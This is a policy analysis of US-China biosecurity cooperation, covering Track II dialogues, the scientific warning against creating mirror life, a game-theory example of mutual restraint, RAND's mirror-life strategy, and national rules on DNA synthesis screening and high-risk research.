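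The participants also discussed the conduct of governments, and both delegations insisted that nuclear facilities should always be off limits to military strikes. This was delicate for the Americans because the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A Track II dialogue with CACDA can therefore address what states do, at least when the Chinese delegates do not have to criticise their own government. Military biology would be harder to discuss, since each side would have to answer questions about its own laboratories.

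The health care dialogue is older and has met more often. It began in 2017 and held its eleventh round in Hangzhou in June 2026. Few channels between the two countries have met as regularly. When COVID-19 stopped travel, the participants met online in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They met again in person in North Carolina in 2023 and returned to China for a meeting in Tianjin in June 2024.

Participants at Tianjin made two practical proposals. The first was "safe harbors", meaning types of data that researchers in both countries could exchange without fear of breaking a security rule. One example was combined figures on avian flu, which bear directly on pandemic risk and contain no individual patient's records. The second was for the two governments to mark out areas where companies and scientists could safely work together.

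American policy then moved in the opposite direction. NIH closed databases to Chinese institutions and ended traditional foreign subawards, which the participants call the main source of money for joint academic research. In their 2026 agreement, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, they acknowledge that conditions for cooperation had worsened since the previous July. They blame the way officials interpret security laws more than the laws themselves, which fits the evidence that scientists withdraw further than the rules require. Nobody has shown that the dialogue prevented something worse, though it may have.

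### Evidence of influence on governments

The clearest recent case concerns military talks, which China cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, told KPBS that the Americans used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, and then negotiated the details officially. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks.

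This is strong evidence because it comes from an official who was involved and the order of events fits. But the White House already wanted the military talks back, so the dialogues helped it carry out a policy rather than persuading it to adopt one. Beran is also about to become president of the National Committee, which runs several Track II dialogues.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had discussed military AI in unofficial talks, says the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet Track II work. He may be right, but participants naturally remember their own contribution, and both leaders had obvious reasons of their own to accept the principle.

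A third case comes closest to testing the dialogues in a crisis. In 2020 parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear through unofficial dialogues, and that the Pentagon's leaders heard of it and telephoned their counterparts to say no attack was coming. This account of how the warning travelled rests on one unnamed person, but if it is accurate, the dialogues carried urgent information that official channels had not. Official channels can fail in a crisis. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call on the crisis line.

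A biological emergency would be a harder test for unofficial dialogues. In 2020 the Chinese side wanted Washington to know it was afraid, but after a laboratory accident it might prefer to say nothing. A Chinese scientist who warned an American friend could be taking a serious personal risk. The health care dialogue discussed the pandemic in July 2020, but by then the virus had been spreading for more than half a year.

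Supporters of Track II also cite the Pugwash conferences, which brought together Western and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. Participants proposed using sealed earthquake detectors to tell secret nuclear tests from natural tremors without foreign inspectors on site. Two senior American officials of the time credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not use the detectors, but the idea helped move stalled negotiations forward. This precedent is useful for biosecurity because scientists found a technical answer to a problem that diplomats had treated as political. Specialists have not yet found an equivalent for biological laboratories.

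Neither government appears to have credited the NTI–CACDA dialogue with a change in policy. Its influence would most likely show in rules on DNA orders.

### Who takes part, what they can say and who pays

Sceptics suspect that organisers invite people who already agree, and the health care dialogue gives them some grounds. Several of its participants work for drug companies or investors that gain from open trade with China, so their warnings against excessive security restrictions are unsurprising. Founders Pledge accepts that dialogues can elevate one group of experts over the rest of a field, and that some have a slight liberal bias. A congressional committee or a defence ministry may reject an agreement reached among such people.

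Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting people whose military ties make them less comfortable guests. Officers of China's nuclear missile force stayed away from the first nuclear strategy talks, then attended in silence, and eventually presented papers that the Americans found valuable. The equivalent in biology would be researchers from military medical institutes, whose work worries the State Department. NTI describes the participants in the biosecurity dialogue only as experts from academia, industry and non-governmental organisations.

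Chinese experts may also be unable to say anything their government has not approved. According to Founders Pledge, they attend only with the Communist Party's permission and often read out prepared statements that follow the official line. The nuclear strategy talks began that way too. Santoro and Gromoll report that it took three to five years of regular meetings before the Chinese participants would say which subjects Beijing was debating. In the late 2000s, they began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans. Small groups and role-playing exercises helped them speak more freely.

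The objection is therefore too strong, but it does apply to new dialogues. By November 2025 the biosecurity dialogue was less than two years old, and two of its three sessions had been online, where participants can't talk privately over dinner and worry more about eavesdropping. The Chinese participants are unlikely to have spoken freely about sensitive laboratories by then. Even the official line has some value, though, because Americans can learn from it what Beijing is prepared to defend.

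Greater candour did not lead to official talks on nuclear strategy either. The Americans had wanted the Track 1.5 meetings to lead to them, but China refused for years. The Chinese side also failed to hold the rounds planned for Beijing in 2018 and 2019, and sent less senior people to Hawaii. The American side suspended the dialogue in 2019.

The nuclear talks depended on one funder, which made them easy to stop. They stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew the money, the Express Tribune reported. They resumed in March 2024, five years after the previous round, and this time Founders Pledge helped to pay. Dawn reported that the Chinese delegates said at that meeting that they would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan. Private donors can therefore revive a dialogue after a government stops funding it, but only a few of them fund this work, and their priorities can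 change too. Some participants also told KPBS that the current Trump administration is less interested in Track II talks than its predecessors were. A five-year gap would probably damage the biosecurity dialogue more, because its participants have had much less time to get to know each other.

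## Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 researchers, some of them from Tianjin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned in *Science* against making mirror life, meaning organisms whose molecules have reversed handedness. A few of the American authors had been working towards such an organism and stopped. Nobody has shown as clear a change of conduct for the Tianjin guidelines or the biosecurity dialogue, although a mirror organism was probably at least a decade away. NTI and CACDA repeated the researchers' position in February 2026, declaring that nobody should ever create mirror life.

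### Mirror molecules and mirror organisms

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right hands, have the same parts but aren't interchangeable. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things almost always use just one of the two forms. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Nobody knows why life uses these forms rather than their mirror images.

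Handedness matters because molecules in the body recognise each other largely by shape. Enzymes don't easily break down a mirror-image protein, and it usually provokes little immune response, so a mirror-image drug can last longer in the body. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by academics at the National University of Singapore, gives the example of etelcalcetide. This drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Left-handed glucose was patented as a sweetener because people can taste it but get no calories from it, though it was too expensive to sell.

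A single mirror molecule can't copy itself or evolve, so any harm it does stays limited. The World Health Organization does not consider such molecules a focus of concern, although its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says they may carry some risk.

Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which would then reproduce unchecked. Because the weakness would lie in immunity itself, the same bacterium might infect people, livestock and crops. Outdoors, the viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might have little effect on it. Most antibiotics would also fail. Doctors could perhaps develop new drugs for people, but it would be impossible to treat all forests and wild animals.

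Evolution can't produce a mirror organism, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Mirror life is therefore unusual among biological risks, because the danger could arise only if a laboratory created such an organism.

### The warning in Science

The Science article *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. The article's authors worked in nine countries and included two Nobel laureates. Among them were Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, and Chenli Liu and Xinguang Zhu of Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes in Shenzhen and Shanghai, respectively. James Tiedje of Michigan State University also listed a post at a university in Shaanxi.

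The authors could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should make a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They included organisms with built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. Evolution or human error could defeat a safeguard, and once one laboratory had made an organism with safeguards, another could remove them fairly easily.

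They also judged that the world would lose little by not creating mirror bacteria. The main practical use for the bacteria would be to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can already make without living cells.

The article cites the Tianjin guidelines as an inspiration for governing mirror life. Zhang and another author, Thomas Inglesby, work at the centres that helped develop those guidelines, at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins respectively. The earlier project may have made it easier for the two institutions to join the new one, though no participant appears to have said so. Tianjin University publicised the warning and quoted Zhang calling scientists "the first line of defense" against misuse. A Chinese state university thus openly supported a research limit that American scientists had also proposed, while co-authorship between the two countries was falling.

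Some of the scientists warning against mirror life had worked towards creating it, which makes their warning more credible. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that recipients of the grant helped write the warning. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who began working on a mirror cell around 2018, but they now want that research to stop.

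Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The researchers known to have given up that goal worked in the United States. There is no equally specific account of a Chinese laboratory doing so, perhaps because none was pursuing it.

### From Asilomar to Singapore

In February 2025, scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the warning. Biologists, most of them from Western countries, had agreed on voluntary safety rules for genetic engineering there in 1975. An article from The Economist, published in Polish by Interia as *Trwają prace nad "życiem lustrzanym"*, argues that a voluntary agreement would no longer be enough. Biotechnology is now a far larger and more profitable industry, and China is one of its main centres.

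Nearly 100 people signed a statement after the 2025 Asilomar meeting. Like the Science article, the statement opposed mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. NTI and CACDA later dropped that condition.

The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the first international conference on mirror life in June 2025. Scientists met again in Manchester that September, mainly to discuss which research should be off limits. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and policymakers had by then agreed that safeguards were needed. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting on 28 and 29 September 2026, four days after President Xi's visit to the White House.

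Chinese involvement is harder to trace in these four meetings than in the Science article. Cuéllar and colleagues say leading scientists in China are among those who agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but they don't name anyone who travelled from China to Asilomar, Paris or Manchester. The Singapore hosts don't identify Chinese participants in their Straits Times article either. None of the four meetings took place in China. A conference there would give Chinese funders and officials more reason to attend, and they could turn a scientific consensus into a rule.

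The meetings have so far continued through trade disputes and new restrictions on joint research. Because no mirror organism exists, scientists can discuss the subject without examining anyone's past conduct, as with the Tianjin guidelines. They also don't have to send samples or patient data abroad to take part. These advantages would disappear if one country suspected the other of secretly making a mirror organism.

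### How certain is the danger?

Nobody can test the central claim directly without creating a mirror bacterium, so the case rests on extrapolation. For example, experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger the production of antibodies, and the technical report infers that immune systems would also respond poorly to a whole mirror bacterium. Asimov Press notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report.

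There are biological reasons to think the worst outcome might not happen. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients in nature. British scientific advisers also pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news, 2026). The bacterium may have trouble attaching to a cell even if the immune system can't recognise it.

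The scientists who issued the warning, most of whom began as sceptics, had considered objections like these. They argue that a mirror bacterium might not need special tools to invade a host if the host's defences were failing anyway. They also think it could find enough usable nutrients in many environments. The nutrient objection therefore seems weaker, but a bacterium that survives in some soils might still be unable to spread worldwide.

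Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the analysis. The German Central Committee on Biological Safety examined it in 2025 and supported its key findings. In June 2026, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall applied a test they had designed for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and concluded that creating mirror organisms fails it. In *More tedium to call out* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, finds their conclusion surprising because the pair have strongly defended such experiments on ordinary viruses. That history also gives their conclusion extra weight.

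Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can still accept a ban on creating mirror organisms, because the organisms have so few uses that making them isn't worth even a small chance of irreversible harm. Uncertainty about the danger matters more for research that has its own benefits but might also lead to mirror life.

The timing is also uncertain. The 2024 Science paper estimated that mirror life was at least ten years away, and the Think Global Health article gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that a concerted effort costing between $500 million and $1 billion might shorten that time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could shorten it considerably. Later in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of normal handedness that could copy its genome, grow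 and divide for a few generations. The cell was neither alive nor a mirror cell, but the result suggests that governments should not plan around the longer estimates.

### Where to stop

Scientists agree much more about the finished mirror organism than about the steps towards it. Adamala and colleagues recommend stopping short of making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of mirror-image building blocks for DNA and RNA. They recommend no new restrictions on other mirror molecules, and they want most research on synthetic cells of normal handedness to continue.

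WHO reports that some scientists would draw a red line earlier, at the mirror ribosome, because it would be an important step towards a working mirror cell. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins, including useful ones, without the slow and expensive chemistry they now require.

An early limit is easier to defend as a safety measure because a laboratory that reached it would still have several difficult steps ahead, giving inspectors or colleagues time to notice a violation. If the limit comes just before the finished organism, one determined group might cross it before anyone could react. But an early limit certainly stops some medical research to prevent a harm that may never happen. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists have a professional interest in protecting their own projects, so biologists should not settle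 the question alone.

The Singapore article questions whether a single line is the best answer and suggests that scrutiny should increase as a project combines more of the capabilities needed for a self-replicating organism. This approach would spare a chemist making one mirror drug from the closest scrutiny, and it could change as the science does. But two rival governments would find it harder to operate, because each would have to judge how close the other's laboratories had come to making such an organism. A rule against mirror ribosomes would at least be clear enough for both sides to recognise a breach.

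The United States and China could both promise never to create mirror life and still disagree about what research the promise allows. If a Shanghai laboratory made a mirror ribosome for drug development, Chinese officials might regard it as ordinary medicine while American officials saw preparation for something worse. Avoiding a security dilemma therefore depends partly on agreeing which intermediate steps are acceptable.

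### A worked example of two states

The following example is invented. Two states each choose between restraint and pursuing mirror life, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for a state, taking everything into account:

- if both restrain, each gets 4
- if both pursue, each gets 2
- a state that restrains while the other pursues gets 0

The right choice depends on what a state gets from pursuing alone.

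Suppose a state gets 5 if it pursues mirror life while the other holds back, because it gains a weapon or a valuable scientific lead. The state that holds back gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both pursue it, each gets 2. Each state does better by pursuing mirror life whatever the other does, so both pursue it and get 2, although they could have had 4. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each would do better by breaking it.

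Now suppose that pursuing mirror life alone is worth 3, because a state values a lead but values a world without mirror life more. If *p* is the chance that the other state refrains, refraining is worth 4*p* on average, and pursuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to refrain should do the same, because it can expect 3.2 instead of 2.8. At 50 per cent it should pursue, because it can expect 2.5 instead of 2. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could still pursue mirror life because they don't trust each other enough.

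Finally, suppose any mirror organism harms both states equally, whoever makes it. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 to each state, and every other outcome is worth 0. If its rival pursues mirror life, a state gets 0 whatever it does, so restraint is never the worse choice, even for a government that doesn't trust its rival at all.

| What a state believes | Pursuing alone | Both pursue | When restraint makes sense |
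|---|---|---|---|
| A lead is worth more than mutual restraint | 5 | 2 | Never |
| A lead is worth less than mutual restraint | 3 | 2 | When the other is at least two-thirds likely to restrain |
| Any creation harms both equally | 0 | 0 | Always at least as good as pursuing |

Even partial agreement about the danger can therefore reduce how much the two governments need to trust each other. If both valued pursuing mirror life at only 1, whether alone or together, each would need only a one-in-four chance that the other would hold back. A scientific assessment that both sides believe could lower the trust they need without inspections. Self-interest made up for a lack of trust in a similar way during the Cold War campaign against smallpox.

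The Economist's article argues that a rational state, or even a terrorist group with definite goals, would gain nothing from a weapon that nobody could control after release. That places real governments close to the last row of the table. The argument is persuasive as long as leaders accept the science. A government that thought it could contain a mirror organism, or protect its own people and crops from it, would belong in one of the first two rows.

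The example also treats each state as one decision-maker, but a private company might misjudge the danger, or an apocalyptic sect might welcome it. The Economist's article mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to build biological weapons. Agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't persuade such a group, but it would help the two countries watch jointly for suspicious orders.

### RAND's plan to begin with China

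On 31 July 2026, RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which is based on similar reasoning. It recommends that the United States first engage other scientific superpowers, "especially China", through open scientific collaboration, shared risk assessments and early agreement on norms. A second line of effort would promote restraint among scientists at home, in allied countries and worldwide, supported by monitoring and verification. One of the report's ten authors, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the warning in *Science*, so the strategy is not an entirely independent endorsement of that warning.

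The usual American approach to sensitive technology is to agree on controls with allies and deny the technology to rivals. Kalra and colleagues think this would be dangerous for mirror life. The materials and skills are spread around the world, so an allied group couldn't keep the knowledge to itself. Chinese officials who saw such a group forming might suspect it was protecting a secret programme and start their own. Allies could also cause a disaster, since a mirror organism from an allied laboratory would be just as harmful as one from a rival's.

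RAND (2026) argues on its project page that the common practice of regulating a technology only after it appears would fail with mirror life, because the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify the first organism could spread quickly. Kalra and colleagues also expect few reliable warning signs before that organism is created. They want work on laws, treaties and international engagement to proceed in parallel, since each takes years.

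The most striking recommendation on mirror life is that the United States should promise never to develop it, even if it suspects another country of doing so. In the worked example, this is sensible only if mirror life harms both sides equally, whoever creates it. If a state gained from matching its rival, unconditional restraint would leave it with a payoff of 0 instead of 2. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the scientists being right about the danger.

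Defensive research is a difficult case. Kalra and colleagues would treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback. The *Science* paper would allow work on detection and treatment if it produced no mirror bacteria or key precursors, and it calls for any countermeasure research to be open and international so that others can trust it. If either country did the same work in a closed military laboratory, its rival might reasonably suspect that the country planned to build a weapon and was trying to make sure it could survive it.

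RAND's strategy conflicts with much of current American policy. It recommends transparent collaboration with Chinese scientists and warns against steps that create mistrust in the field. The National Science Foundation's ban on most collaboration with Chinese institutions would bar NSF-funded scientists from much of this collaboration. Officials could make an exception for mirror life, but only if someone requested it.

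### What the two governments have done

The United States has banned government funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The Trump administration published a government-wide policy on high-risk research on 28 July 2026, and a footnote says that the prohibited work "includes creation of mirror organisms", according to Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The *Science* paper had called for funders to do exactly this. But the ban doesn't stop a company or foundation from paying for the work itself, and the quoted wording doesn't settle whether a mirror ribosome counts. The policy also restricts work with China, though the extent is unclear, and this could make it harder for scientists from the two countries to assess the danger together.

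China's official position is less clear. CACDA and Tianjin University have backed restraint, but neither can bind Chinese laboratories or funders, so their support is weaker evidence of the government's position than a published rule would be.

In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee supports a worldwide moratorium. Neither body can impose a moratorium, and no binding global prohibition exists.

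Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, NTI's chief executive, Christine Wormuth, urged them to promote national and international frameworks against mirror life (*NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*). RBC-Ukraine's news report *Дзеркальне життя* later stated that the two leaders were due to include a ban on mirror life in the agenda for their September meeting in Washington, but it gave no source for this and did not say that either of them had raised the matter.

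Accounts of the September summit do not suggest that Trump and Xi discussed mirror life. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists the results as new mechanisms on trade and investment and a dialogue on AI. An AFP report, Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi’s US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026), identifies only two concrete deals: an invitation for 100,000 young Americans to visit China and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. It quotes Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, who calculated that the leaders spent less than two hours in direct meetings. Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump’s meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn’t—achieved* (2026) says Trump showed little interest in security and defence. Either leader may have mentioned mirror life privately, but there is no public evidence of this, and neither government has announced an agreement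 on it.

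## National rules on DNA orders and dangerous research

The American ban on funding mirror organisms is one line in a domestic research policy, which Washington could adopt without Beijing's consent. Rivals can lower a shared risk this way, by each regulating its own companies and laboratories. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, contrasts this with arms control. A state that gives up missiles on its own becomes weaker than its rival, so it wants a treaty and a way to catch cheats. But making DNA companies check their customers hinders terrorists at home even if the rival doesn't follow, and the state loses little by doing it. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated cooperation", in which each government does something it wants to do anyway and lets the other see the result.

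The United States has made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal research money, while China has so far left the decision to companies. Both countries have binding rules on dangerous research, but China's apply to everyone and the main American ones apply only to people who take federal funds.

### Why a gap abroad matters

DNA companies ship across borders, so a customer whom one company refuses can try another in a different country. Suppose, for illustration, that American suppliers refuse nine out of ten suspicious orders and Chinese suppliers refuse half. If every customer the Americans refuse then tries a Chinese supplier, 55 per cent of the suspicious customers get the DNA: the 10 per cent whom the Americans missed, plus half of the other 90 per cent. If Chinese suppliers also refused nine out of ten, the figure would fall to 19 per cent. Washington therefore has an interest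 in Chinese rules. Reporting matters too, because a customer whom the first supplier reports to the police may never get to place a second order.

About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Yet the Chinese market made up only about an eighth of world sales in 2023, according to figures in Zhang's *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025). Many Chinese suppliers are therefore probably small, and small companies have the least money to spend on checks.

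### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a university researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a diagnostic test. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins and finds a match. A match can have a legitimate explanation, so the company's staff then check the customer. They may ask about the purpose of the order, the university's internal approval, its biosafety officer and the researcher's earlier publications, according to *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, a review from Tianjin University (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025). If the answers are satisfactory, the company ships the gene. Otherwise it holds the order and reports it.

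According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers are responsible only for detecting and refusing suspicious orders, while governments investigate whether someone dangerous is behind them. Much of the expense of screening comes from false alarms, because the software also flags harmless genes from dangerous organisms, and a person has to review them.

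### The American rule on DNA orders

The US government first published voluntary guidance for screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it as a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

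The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the benchtop machines that make them. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

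The biggest change is in how the government checks compliance. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now test suppliers and their software and maintain the list of worrying sequences. Approved screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose funding immediately and be barred from new federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

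The rule binds only people who take federal money. Private laboratories can buy from anyone, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for certification. The rule won't take full effect until October 2027, and a future president could change it.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, reported that American specialists welcomed the US policy on synthetic DNA with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Demonstrated cooperation depends on the other side noticing it, and the article, published in Beijing a week after the policy, let Chinese scientists read about both the rule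 and its limits.

Only Congress can extend the requirement to every American supplier. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A narrower House bill followed in August. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

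### Screening in China

China has no equivalent rule. Wang, Sun and Zhang wrote in September 2025 that no national law explicitly required suppliers to screen, and ChinaTalk reported in 2026 that China still had no mandatory system. Article 63 of China's Biosecurity Law requires government departments to monitor the making and transfer of organisms, toxins and equipment that someone could use for bioterrorism. Officials could base a screening rule on this article, but it places no specific duty on DNA companies.

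Weiwen Zhang, who also signed the warning about mirror life, has reported on a survey of Chinese DNA companies that ended in March 2025. The companies applied lower standards to domestic orders than to international ones. Their record-keeping varied, and only some had a system for reporting suspicious orders. They had very low profit margins and worried about the cost of mandatory screening.

Export controls probably explain why foreign orders get more attention. In most countries, they are the main laws under which a DNA supplier can be punished, and they apply only when it ships dangerous material abroad without a licence. A Chinese company therefore runs less legal risk with a customer in Shanghai than with one in Boston. Since an outbreak caused by a domestic customer would probably hit China first, Beijing has a good reason to regulate domestic orders too, even if Washington does nothing.

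A rule for everyone would partly address the companies' understandable worry about cost, because careful companies would no longer lose business to cheaper ones that skip the checks. ChinaTalk also points out that DNA synthesis is a tiny part of developing a drug, so a small rise in its price would hardly slow biotechnology. That is true for drug developers, but a small DNA supplier with thin margins might still struggle.

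### Industry groups and international standards

Chinese and American companies already follow some of the same rules voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), founded in 2009, has about 40 members, which agree to screen orders and customers under a common protocol. The Chinese company BGI joined in 2017, and GenScript, another large supplier with Chinese roots, is also a member. The consortium updated its protocol in 2024 to match new American guidance, so the guidance affected some Chinese laboratories without any negotiation between the governments.

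The IGSC can't force non-members to screen DNA orders, and it can't fine anyone who doesn't. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, an industry executive argues that even a regulation is little better than voluntary guidance if nobody audits compliance.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for synthetic genes in 2024. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, it advises producers to check sequences against lists of pathogens and toxins and to have a procedure for verifying that customers and end users are legitimate. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. IBBIS, a non-profit based in Switzerland, offers suppliers free screening software and has worked with Chinese companies and experts.

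Wang, Sun and Zhang support screening but object to the American law built into some of these tools. Under US guidance, suppliers should check foreign orders against an American export-control list and customers against American lists of restricted people and organisations. A Chinese institute could therefore have trouble buying DNA because of a trade dispute unrelated to pathogens. Wang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether Chinese law requires a security review before order data leaves the country. They want China to build its own screening system and take part in writing international standards.

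This is a fair objection, because the same customer check can be used to stop a terrorist or to enforce a sanction. But if each country used a completely separate list, a sequence that one treated as dangerous might pass unnoticed in the other. ChinaTalk suggests a minimal shared baseline that would specify which kinds of sequences trigger a review and what suppliers must find out about a customer. Each government could then add its own restrictions.

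American buying power might spread screening without any such agreement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep access to the US market. This would work best where companies expect to keep selling to Americans, but Congress has moved to restrict purchases from Chinese companies. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring intelligence community procurement of domestic United States production of synthetic DNA* provides for a policy that bars intelligence agencies from contracting with Chinese biotechnology suppliers, and the BIOSECURE Act may exclude others from federally funded work. A Chinese company that expects to lose its American customers anyway gains little from American certification.

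### How many companies comply

According to ChinaTalk, companies with roughly 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. Both could be right, because a few large companies make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it.

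The share of capacity indicates how likely a supplier is to check an ordinary order. The number of companies that don't screen is a better measure of the remaining danger, because a determined buyer needs only one of them. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security, therefore bases its target on the number of companies. It wants more than 80 per cent of them to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026).

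Neither estimate shows how well the checks work. NIST's tests should provide better evidence on suppliers that want American certification, but no Chinese agency has announced similar tests.

### The American policy on dangerous research

Screening controls who can buy genetic material, and research oversight controls what laboratories do with it. In May 2025 the United States had no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception was the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins.

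The July 2026 policy that bans funding for mirror organisms is built on a different principle. Earlier oversight started from a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy starts from the possible consequences of the research, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project belongs in this category if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

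- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Under a list, a laboratory can easily tell whether its virus is covered, but a new or altered virus may be missing. The new approach covers agents that nobody has thought to list, but scientists have to predict their results. Two committees could reasonably disagree about whether an outcome meets the policy's standard, which is that experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". By September two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, were collecting suggestions on how to clarify the guidance, according to Pandora Report's *Syria's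 Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026). The select agent list also remains in force, so American laboratories now have to follow both systems.

A scientist who applies for federal money must first state in writing whether the project might qualify as dangerous. If it might, a university committee of at least five people weighs the risks and benefits. Before the agency can fund the project, an independent national board reviews it and recommends whether it can go ahead, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. The penalties resemble those for DNA orders and include up to five years without federal life sciences funding.

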